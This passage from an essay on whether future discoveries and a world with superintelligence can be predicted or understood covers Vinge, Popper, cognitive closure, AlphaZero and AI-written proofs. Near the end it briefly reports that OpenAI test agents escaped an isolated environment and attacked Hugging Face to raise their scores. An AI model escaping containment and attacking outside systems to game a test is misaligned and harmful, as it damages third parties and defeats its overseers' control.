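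The forecaster did not need to know how engineers would reach the predicted number, and the forecast was right even though informed people were wrong about the method. Engineers used ultraviolet lasers, copper wiring and transistors that stick up from the chip like fins, among other things. In the 1980s many experts expected that light would soon be too coarse to print the circuits and that X-rays would replace it. IBM installed a particle accelerator in New York State to produce the X-rays, but chipmakers found ways to keep using light.

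The forecaster claims only that someone will find a technique, and can do so without describing it. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted, without inventing anything, that within ten years someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them.

Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that future knowledge is largely inscrutable to us, except for facts about the past. He also notes that forecasts become less secure as they become more informative. In 1975, for example, it was very safe to predict that chips would improve, and riskier to predict that transistor counts would double every two years. A prediction that engineers would one day print circuits with a 193-nanometre laser shining through water would have been correct, but anyone who could justify it then would already have done a good part of the research.

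MacIntyre accepted that researchers can explain how often discoveries occur, citing Price. In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. If they choose at random, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Because the number of apples is arbitrary, only the proportions can be compared. They are close, and the calculation does not depend on what anyone discovered.

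A count is predictable when it covers many small events. If a field makes 100 discoveries in an average decade, and they occur at random, the number will be between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time. If it makes only one in an average decade, there is a 37 per cent chance of none in the next decade and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The content of discoveries therefore does affect quantities, because a single rare discovery can change the speed of everything else, and nobody can say when it will come.

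In the same book, Popper also warned that even a trend that had lasted for thousands of years, such as population growth, might change within a decade. Von Foerster's doomsday formula, published three years later, failed because the population trend changed. Popper was right that a trend is not a law, but this makes forecasts from trends risky, not impossible, and tests on past data can show how risky they are. MacIntyre, who had a very low opinion of social forecasting, cites a case in which extrapolating the average growth rate of the previous ten years predicted economic growth better than the most sophisticated economic theory did.

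### Inventions foreseen in outline

Forecasters have sometimes been right about content as well. Isaac Newton described a cannon on a very high mountain, firing balls faster and faster until one of them travels all the way round the Earth. The speed required follows from his own physics. It is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the radius of the Earth, or about 7.9 kilometres per second. No cannon could reach it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for what a rocket would need:

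Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket at launch and m₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 2,700 times as much at launch as after burning its fuel. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, the exhaust speed is about 4.4 kilometres per second and the ratio falls to 6. Air resistance and the climb against gravity raise both ratios. Engineers still had to develop the pumps, alloys and guidance systems, and Sputnik reached orbit 54 years later.

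MacIntyre answers such cases by saying that a flying machine merely combines two concepts people already had, those of a bird and a machine, so it is new but not *radically* new. This saves the argument but narrows it greatly, to inventions that require concepts nobody has yet, and nobody can say how many of those the next century will bring. Many other inventions, such as a pill that cures Alzheimer's disease, are easy to describe but hard to make.

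*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) helps to explain why the eighteenth-century forecasters did best with things that people already wanted. Arthur describes invention as linking a need with an effect that can satisfy it. A forecaster can name a need in advance, but when people discover the effect by accident, as they did with X-rays, there is little to forecast before the discovery. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* calls it fundamentally impossible to predict future innovations in goods and services. This fits X-ray machines in 1890, before X-rays were discovered, but not rockets in 1903, when the effect they depend on was already known.

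### An observer who knows more

The story of the wheel supports MacIntyre's argument only because the forecaster doesn't already know about wheels. A visitor from a society with carts could watch the Stone Age pair and reasonably predict that their descendants would invent the wheel. Teachers make a similar prediction when they expect a class to understand calculus by the summer. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an outsider who knows more than the people they are observing.

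Rummens and Cuypers argue that if the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it who knew its laws and its exact state at one time could predict everything in it, including every discovery. An observer inside the universe could not, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a computer must print a prediction, 0 or 1, of which number a machine will choose. The machine reads the printout and always chooses the other number, so either prediction would be wrong. This is called the paradox of predictability. Takács draws the stronger conclusion from it that no omniscient predictor can exist at all.

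This paradox arises only if the machine is given the prediction. Similarly, if the visitor with the cart describes the wheel, the pair have it immediately and her predicted date is wrong, but if she keeps quiet, she may well be right.

Human science has no such visitor. An AI system that had privately worked out what scientists were about to find could fill that role, but it could not predict its own discoveries in the same way. MacIntyre imagined computers that gather information, pursue goals and make decisions, and concluded that they, like people, could not predict radically new concepts.

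### A horizon that moves with the present

Popper's argument only slightly weakens the trend conclusion, that the growth curve shows how far ahead of us the future will be. It cannot refute a forecast of the price of computing, though it gives a reason to distrust one that runs for a century. It is a much stronger objection to using the curve to predict what the future will contain. Even if this century held 20,000 years of progress, nobody could work out from that number what anyone would know at the end of it.

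The horizon conclusion resembles Popper's argument but does not follow from it. Vinge expects useful forecasting to fail when superintelligence arrives, but Popper's argument gives no reason to expect it to fail at any particular time. The argument applies to human science as much as to machines, and it applied in 1750 and 1890 too. Every generation has been unable to foresee some of the next generation's ideas, and this limit moves forward as people learn more.

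Faster progress would reduce how many years ahead people can predict. If researchers can guess the rough content of the next ten years of work, and research then speeds up tenfold, the same guesses will cover only one year. That would be a serious loss for anyone who has to plan, but it would come gradually, since a doubling of speed would still leave five years. A sudden break would require discoveries that differ from earlier ones in more than their timing, perhaps because people could not understand them even after the machines explained them.

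## What "beyond human comprehension" can mean

People call a thing incomprehensible for at least five reasons. They may not have learned it yet. It may be too large for one person, though a group can manage it. It may arrive too fast to follow. They may be able to check that it is correct without seeing why. Or human minds may be unable to understand it, however much time and teaching they get. Discoveries by a superintelligence could be incomprehensible in any of these ways, but only the last would be permanent.

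Galois theory was once incomprehensible because nobody had learned it, but undergraduates now learn it in a term. In 1831 Évariste Galois sent the French Academy of Sciences a paper on which equations can be solved by a formula. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the best mathematicians in France, reported that he had made every effort to understand the proof and had failed.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is too large for one person to grasp in full. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages across several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages of work. Specialists understand each part, but probably nobody has checked the whole proof.

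Some events happen too fast for people to understand at the time. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, while automated programs traded within fractions of a second. Regulators published their full explanation almost five months later. The explanation isn't especially hard to understand, but no trader could have worked it out during the crash.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof that people can check but not understand. They asked whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed by computer that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. Other programs can verify the 200-terabyte proof, but nobody knows why the limit is 7,825.

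The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates closure with rats. They can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot acquire the concept of a prime number. There is no agreed human example. People can at most suspect that the answer to a particular question is out of reach.

The comparison with 1750 is evidence only about what people have not yet learned, because the visitor has the same kind of brain as the people who could teach him. The amount of modern technology is no more of an obstacle to him than to anyone else, and the change is too fast for him only because the time machine skips the years in between.

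### The case for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave cognitive closure its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys may therefore be able to grasp a property that rats can't. A property can be closed to a mind without being supernatural or even complicated.

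McGinn's own candidate is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He thinks that this property exists but that people have no way to discover it. Introspection shows them their experiences but not the brain, and perception, even with the best instruments, shows them only cells and electrical signals. He argues that scientists could not infer the property as the best explanation of what they observe either, because they can explain observations of the brain with further physical properties and would never have a reason to bring in consciousness.

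The step about inference is the weakest in McGinn's argument. Physicists use concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything they perceive. McGinn thinks people form such concepts by analogy with things they can observe, but nobody knows in advance how far analogy can extend. The long failure to explain consciousness is also what we would expect if the problem were hard but solvable.

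In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that every mind's built-in structure affects which ideas it can entertain. Hardly anyone believes a spider could think every possible thought, and Fodor saw no reason for humans to be the one exception. Chomsky similarly divides open questions into problems, which people may be able to solve, and mysteries, which exceed their abilities. He thinks limits and abilities have the same source. The genes that let an embryo grow into a human also prevent it from growing into a bird, and the capacities that let children learn a language quickly also prevent them from learning some other possible languages.

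These arguments make it likely that there is a limit somewhere, but they don't establish where it is. Chomsky's own example also shows how people can get around one. Linguists can write down the rules of a language that no child would acquire naturally, and adults can then work out its sentences as a puzzle. Writing and mathematical notation have extended what people can think about, and an embryo has no equivalent. Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), added that animals are a poor model for the supposed limits of human understanding. A monkey cannot understand the question of what an electron is, let alone the answer, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn says they cannot answer. Understanding a question doesn't guarantee that one can understand the answer, but Dennett's point greatly weakens the case for closure based on rats and monkeys.

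Chomsky has also suggested that physicists already gave up on one kind of understanding. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet his theory of gravity implied that it could. Later physicists accepted the theory because it worked. In Chomsky's account, they stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. If he is right, people have gone three centuries without this kind of understanding and have still learned to predict eclipses to the second.

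### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge applied the comparison with animals to superintelligence. He thought humans would understand posthumans, the minds that come after ours, no better than goldfish understand humans.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to be incapable of abstract thought, not because people are a certain distance above them. In theories of language and computation, restricted systems differ sharply from general ones. A bee's dance can indicate where to find food, for example, while a human language can express claims about anything. Hanson argued that a mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. He accepted that people might need new concepts to understand some future minds, but he saw no reason why they could not develop those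 concepts or have them explained. People had already learned a good deal about quantum computers, for instance, after a few years of serious work.

Another participant in that discussion made the stronger claim that any general mind can understand whatever another general mind can, given enough time and memory.

Hanson's reply shows that there is a line between goldfish and people, but it doesn't rule out further lines above people. The best evidence against a further line comes from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory can calculate anything that any known kind of machine can, including a quantum computer, although it may take far longer. The argument therefore assumes that limits on time and memory don't matter.

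Kelly, who also criticised Kurzweil's milestones, describes intelligence as many different abilities, each with its own scale, so he rejects the idea of a single ladder from goldfish to people to superintelligence. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that AI systems will be alien to people but not above them.

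The first half of this seems right, and it undermines any estimate of how far above us a superintelligence would be. But a comparison doesn't always need a single scale. A new laptop beats one from 1990 in speed, memory and storage, so we can call it better without weighing these against each other. A machine could likewise exceed people in every kind of thinking they care about. If there are many kinds of intelligence, closure also becomes more plausible, since humans might lack one entirely, as goldfish lack language. Kelly himself expects engineers to build modes of thinking not found in biology.

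### From computable to understandable

David Deutsch makes the most ambitious case against closure in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand any explanation that any other being can. Human brains can carry out any computation if they have enough time and external memory. A superintelligence's thinking is also computation, so on Deutsch's view it could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with computers. He also argues that calling part of the world inexplicable is an appeal to the supernatural. This second argument doesn't apply to McGinn, who thinks that consciousness has a natural explanation that a different kind of mind might well understand.

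The first argument looks weaker once time is taken into account. As Kelly puts it, all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time". Suppose a woman carries out one step of a calculation every second, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year. In a fifty-year career, she completes 360 million steps. If a large language model needs a trillion operations to produce each word, she would need about 2,800 careers to produce one word.

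She also wouldn't understand the word when it came. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People still argue about whether the man and book together understand the questions, but the man clearly doesn't. So a person could carry out every step of another mind's thinking without understanding it.

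Deutsch could reply that people rarely need every step. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes almost a million additions. Pairing the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. Anyone who sees this understands the result better than someone who did every addition. Whether people can understand a superintelligence's results may therefore depend on whether those results have short explanations.

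A method that goes back to Gödel shows how large the difference can be. In a formal system, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, the system would prove something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true, and in principle a computer could prove it inside the system by checking every possible shorter proof. That proof would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet we can see why the statement is true in a few sentences, because we can reason about the system from outside.

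A new point of view can thus replace an impossibly long proof with a short one, which supports Deutsch. But nobody can count on finding one. Church proved that no computer program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. A program could do this if it could always calculate how long a statement's shortest proof could be, if it has one, because it could then try every proof up to that length. In any formal system rich enough for ordinary mathematics, some theorems therefore have no proof of manageable length, and moving to a stronger system only changes which theorems these are.

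Nobody knows whether this affects any theorem that people care about. Where it does, the obstacle is length rather than a missing concept, so it isn't closure in McGinn's sense. But the distinction makes no practical difference to someone with fifty years to study. Deutsch may be right that people can understand anything in principle, but we can infer little from that about how much they could learn from a superintelligence in a lifetime.

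### Teaching grandmasters

Machines that already surpass people in some field provide a way to test these ideas. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero had learned anything the best human players did not know, and whether those players could learn it.

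AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and her colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguish the continuation the program rated best from worse ones it had searched. They treated each unnamed pattern as a possible concept. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. After training on positions that illustrated a concept, the weaker version had to choose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

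In the human study, four of the world's leading grandmasters first solved a set of positions without help. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new positions that used the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last set than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each player solved only a dozen or so positions in each round, so the smallest improvement was about one extra correct answer. There was also no control group, and the players may only have learned to expect strange moves. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain all the improvement. The study suggests that people can learn some of the AlphaZero knowledge they at first found incomprehensible, as later mathematicians learned the Galois theory that Poisson could not follow.

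The way the concepts were selected limits what we can conclude from this. Schut and her colleagues discarded every concept that the weaker program could not learn, so they tested the grandmasters only on concepts that had already proved teachable. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could ever learn, this method would probably have excluded them.

### Proofs that machines wrote

Mathematicians began to argue about the difference between checking a proof and understanding it long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. If some maps needed five, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer checked that a four-colouring of a smaller map would always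 lead to a four-colouring of the whole map, so a smallest map that needs five colours cannot exist.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof, since no mathematician had surveyed all of it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls Haken's estimate that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages. At twenty pages per working day, one person could read that in six years, and a team could divide it up. People also devised the strategy, and the computer's work was tedious but not deep. The proof is therefore hard to comprehend mostly because of its size. It disappointed many mathematicians because its long list of cases gives no simple reason why four colors are enough. To that extent, they could check the theorem without fully understanding it.

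The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 was harder for people to understand. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. An internal AI system had written the 166-page proof and a 616,000-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

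Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. At that point, it was as clear a case of checking without understanding as the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers. Reading the Lean version would not have helped much. At a minute per line, a person would need about five working years to read it, and could approve every step without seeing the idea, like the man with the rule book.

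The rewriting of OpenAI's proof began almost at once. Before the end of September, Lei and Ren (2026) published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, which they called a readable version of part of the proof. It covers the construction of the basic flow and includes a new, simpler model that makes the innermost region easier to understand. They claimed no original mathematics. *Part II* (2026) followed in November and deals with the rapid oscillations that cancel the remaining error. Other mathematicians had been working towards a similar result, and Gamburd reports that one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, explained the main ideas of his own related proof to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. The difficulty of OpenAI's manuscript was therefore at least partly temporary, and some of it came from the way the manuscript was written.

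*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians had therefore spent a month struggling to understand an argument the computer had not checked. A Lean check guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, so people still have to read the statement and decide whether it means what they think it does.

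### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, arranged in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Some manuscripts are up to 200 pages long. A specialist who needed a month for each family would take 31 years to read them all. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

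Speed is the main obstacle here. Mathematicians could divide the work, but only a few people can judge each result, and the model can produce new ones far faster than they can read them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November mathematicians expected to need months or years to understand all the material.

Verification has gone faster than understanding but is also far from complete. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof by then. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those without a formal proof. His worry is reasonable.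 *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written by the developers of the checking tool OSVerify, reports that the tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's reviewers had missed these mistakes, but correcting them left the main conclusions intact. The tool also found a fatal error in another AI-written proof after three reviews by other AI systems had found nothing wrong.

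Even specialists can find individual manuscripts unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. He knew the problem well, so neither the size nor the speed of the release can explain his reaction.

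Bad writing can explain much of the difficulty of following AI-written proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares Lean proofs from 96 OpenAI projects with mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. Mathematicians can shorten a proof by proving a repeated piece of reasoning once and referring back to it. Aryal found that mathlib achieves 73 per cent of the shortening possible by this method, while OpenAI's proofs achieve only 31 per cent. For proofs that don't use Lean's automated tools, the figures are 86 and 55 per cent. The AI-written proofs also contain many unnecessary intermediate claims. These results are for formal proofs, and the versions written in ordinary prose may differ, but they suggest poor organisation rather than concepts that people cannot grasp.

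In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the most prominent families. Many of the proofs apply established methods where nobody had used them before. Xie also found devices that seemed new, but no new theory on the scale of the great theories of modern mathematics. One of the new lemmas led to a further theorem about circuit size, so some of this material is already usable. But AI systems did much of the reading for the survey, and Xie did not verify the proofs, so the survey is only weak evidence that people will be able to follow them all.

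Gamburd expects proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, because the training rewards any proof that passes the checker, whether or not people can follow it. Companies could change what they reward. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check, while training it to convince a weaker model that was checking its work made them easier to check. Nobody knows whether this would work for a proof like the 1,147-page one behind OpenAI's claimed result on Yang–Mills theory, an important part of particle physics. Outsiders do not understand that proof because they have not seen it. By early November, OpenAI was still withholding it while five physicists decided what to do with it.

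None of these cases shows closure, but they were not good tests for it. A better test would need a machine that is good at explaining, experts who spend years learning from it, and a result that they still cannot grasp. Even then, Deutsch could say that they needed more time or a better explanation, much as the classification of finite simple groups needed another 1,200 pages. If the experts did understand the result, that would show only that people can understand that result. McGinn could still say that the ideas closed to us are among those nobody has managed to explain.

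## Whether a world with superintelligence is unknowable

People can predict things they do not understand. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Similarly, a superintelligence might have ideas that nobody can follow and still affect the world in predictable ways. Vernor Vinge thought otherwise, and wrote in his 1993 symposium paper that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades.

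Two years later, in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge went further and called the world after the singularity "completely unknowable".

### A wall with a date

Vinge's prediction that the wall would come between 2005 and 2030 depended both on steady improvement in computer hardware and on how much hardware a mind requires, and experts disagreed about the second. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge cites, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Most participants thought computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than usually assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smallest of these gaps closes in 20 years and the largest in 66, which puts the wall in 2012 or 2058.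 Vinge added that with the largest gap there might be no singularity, because chips would become too complex to design before they were powerful enough.

Vinge could consistently extend the trend only as far as the wall, but he also described what lies beyond it. In the last part of the paper, he expects minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and can copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. He expects programs of roughly human ability to work as components of larger minds. He also thinks that any mind that lives long enough must keep growing, or it would start to repeat itself.

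When Kelly asked him what date he would visit if he could travel through time and return, Vinge chose fifty years ahead. He expected that by then either the singularity would have happened or it would be clear why it couldn't, and he thought the information might be profitable if he came back. This suggests he thought the world after the singularity was unknowable from the present, but that a visitor could learn about it.

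Whether there is a wall also depends on what kind of superintelligence arrives. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly" superhuman. At a million times normal speed, it would do more than 50,000 years of thinking in three weeks, but its thoughts would be familiar in kind. "Strong" superhumanity would differ from us as we differ from dogs, and a dog's mind would not reach human insights however fast it ran. Vinge's argument for a wall concerns the strong kind. If the first superintelligence is a huge number of fast researchers no cleverer than people, as in Eth and Davidson's scenario, his argument does not imply a wall at that point.

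### Thirteen comments and a reply

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Most of these critics objected to the word "unknowable". They accepted that machines could match people, which the critics Vinge was used to had doubted.

Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" covered three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast at some point. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some date we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom thought it was probably a mistake to make unpredictability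 part of the definition, because that discouraged people from thinking further. Anyone who believed the singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they could not tell which actions would help.

That is a reason to hope that Vinge was wrong, but it does not show that he was. In an earlier exchange with Hanson, Leitl (1998) drew the opposite practical lesson. He thought it dangerous to believe that forecasts across decades of dramatic growth could be useful, because this belief gives people the illusion that they can plan sensibly.

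Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable through economic reasoning. His boldest suggestion was that the future would depend on the values of the first superintelligence. It would share its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, and it would be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built, and work out which world each would lead to. Bostrom admitted that this might be hard to calculate. Someone might know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible without knowing what arrangement of matter achieves that, or what it would be like to live there.

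Expansion into space is the more robust of these predictions, because a single system that seeks more matter and energy would be enough to start it. The prediction about values is much weaker, because it assumes that the makers succeed in giving AI the values they intend. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said that researchers were "not clearly on track" to work out how to align AI with human interests. If a serious mistake is likely, the forecaster's list must also include values that nobody chose, and such a list has no obvious end.

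The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he held that to predict something is to give unequal probabilities to different futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to than Bob Dole. The idea that nobody could usefully make such predictions about a world with superintelligence seemed ridiculous to Nielsen.

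This makes prediction too easy, because anyone can write down unequal probabilities. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a forecaster gives one of them 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. On the usual scoring rules, she does better than someone who gives each outcome 25 per cent only if her favoured outcome happens nearly half the time. Election forecasters can check their probabilities against earlier elections, but nobody has a record of forecasts about worlds with superintelligence, so unequal probabilities about them need some other support.

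Nielsen argued that physics and computer science rule out some futures. Relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry a message into the past, so a machine that sends one is very unlikely, however clever its designer. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only equations from the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future machines without waiting for new physics. Some computations are also provably slow. One of Nielsen's examples is working out what an enormous logic circuit does from a very short description of it. On an ordinary computer, the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the description. Nielsen said this had also been proven for quantum computers, but as far as is known, that is still an open question. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about politics or social institutions in a world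 with superintelligence.

Hanson wrote that our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than stopping at a wall. People already run companies and power grids that no single person understands, so he didn't think the limits of individual minds implied a sudden break. He had also written a paper that used economics to predict life after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, enjoyed the paper but objected that it started from reasonable but unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want.

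If superintelligence is a wall beyond which all forecasts fail, but the date of its arrival is unknown, then today's forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look, just as they would in a fog. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of reaching the wall. A forecast that would otherwise be certain then has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. The two differ for forecasts that begin "once superintelligence exists". These are worthless if there is a wall, but in a fog they are only less reliable than forecasts about next year.

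Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the open debate, pointed out that a creature can predict a much cleverer one in the few respects that matter to it. A butterfly models a human being only as a "possible threat", and flying away is a good response. Lice and cockroaches have lived among people for thousands of years with similarly simple models of human behaviour.

### What Vinge gave up

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds in a general way, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He even described a superhuman that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no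 deeper than a person, but its intuition would be extraordinarily good because vast unconscious processing would support its decisions.

He also explained that by "singularity" he meant only that a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. This happens often in science. For example, a model of liquid water fails at 100 °C, and engineers switch to a model of steam. The failure of a model is much less alarming than a world about which nothing can be known.

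Vinge also thought that if the builders of very large systems gave up deterministic engineering for biological methods, it would be a sign that the singularity was probably on its way. He thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than design in detail, began to dominate image recognition in 2012, fourteen years after he wrote this. The forecast was good, but it was about the approach to the wall, and he had never said that the approach was unpredictable.

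Hanson was mostly satisfied. He accepted "qualitatively less understandable" and granted that future technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours. He and Vinge still disagreed about the timing. Most thoughtful people, Hanson wrote, would agree that our descendants a billion years from now could be very hard to envision, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge argued by analogy that people can test ideas thousands of times faster than natural selection because they do it in imagination rather than on living animals, and that machines would run such simulations faster still. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, while computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

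Nine days later, Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. Vinge did not keep to the milder wording. He later told *Reason* that events after the singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Brand wrote in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of one of Vinge's talks, that Vinge still considered what lay beyond the singularity unknowable.

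### Predicting the result without the moves

A club chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger opponent, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as he is. But she can be fairly sure that she will lose. Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 50 per cent against an equal opponent, 91 per cent with a lead of 400 points and 99 per cent with a lead of 800. As the gap grows, the weaker player can usually predict the result more confidently, even though she gets worse at predicting the moves.

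*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes contributors to the online encyclopedia Arbital, who call this Vingean uncertainty. They use the idea to reject the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

Chess makes this kind of prediction unusually easy. Everyone knows the opponent wants to win. The rules define every legal move, so he can't win by doing something they don't allow. The ratings come from thousands of earlier games under the same rules. Only one player is much stronger.

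In the real world, an observer rarely has a full list of the actions open to a system, so she can miss the most important consequences even if she knows its goal. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to try to get better test scores. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to score well could have predicted that they would keep trying, but she would probably have watched for clever answers inside the test, and the attack happened outside it.

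A superintelligence's goals are also harder to establish than a chess player's, and two equally capable superintelligences might have incompatible goals. Neither would have an advantage in ability, so Vingean uncertainty would no longer help to predict the result.

An observer can sometimes draw conclusions about an agent without knowing its goal. An Arbital article describes people finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that it carries fluids and electricity efficiently, and that somebody very capable built it, without knowing what it was for. Similarly, almost any large project needs energy, so a superintelligence will probably try to get some if it has a large project, though it may not have one.

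### A proof that prediction is impossible

Yampolskiy turns the chess argument into a general proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

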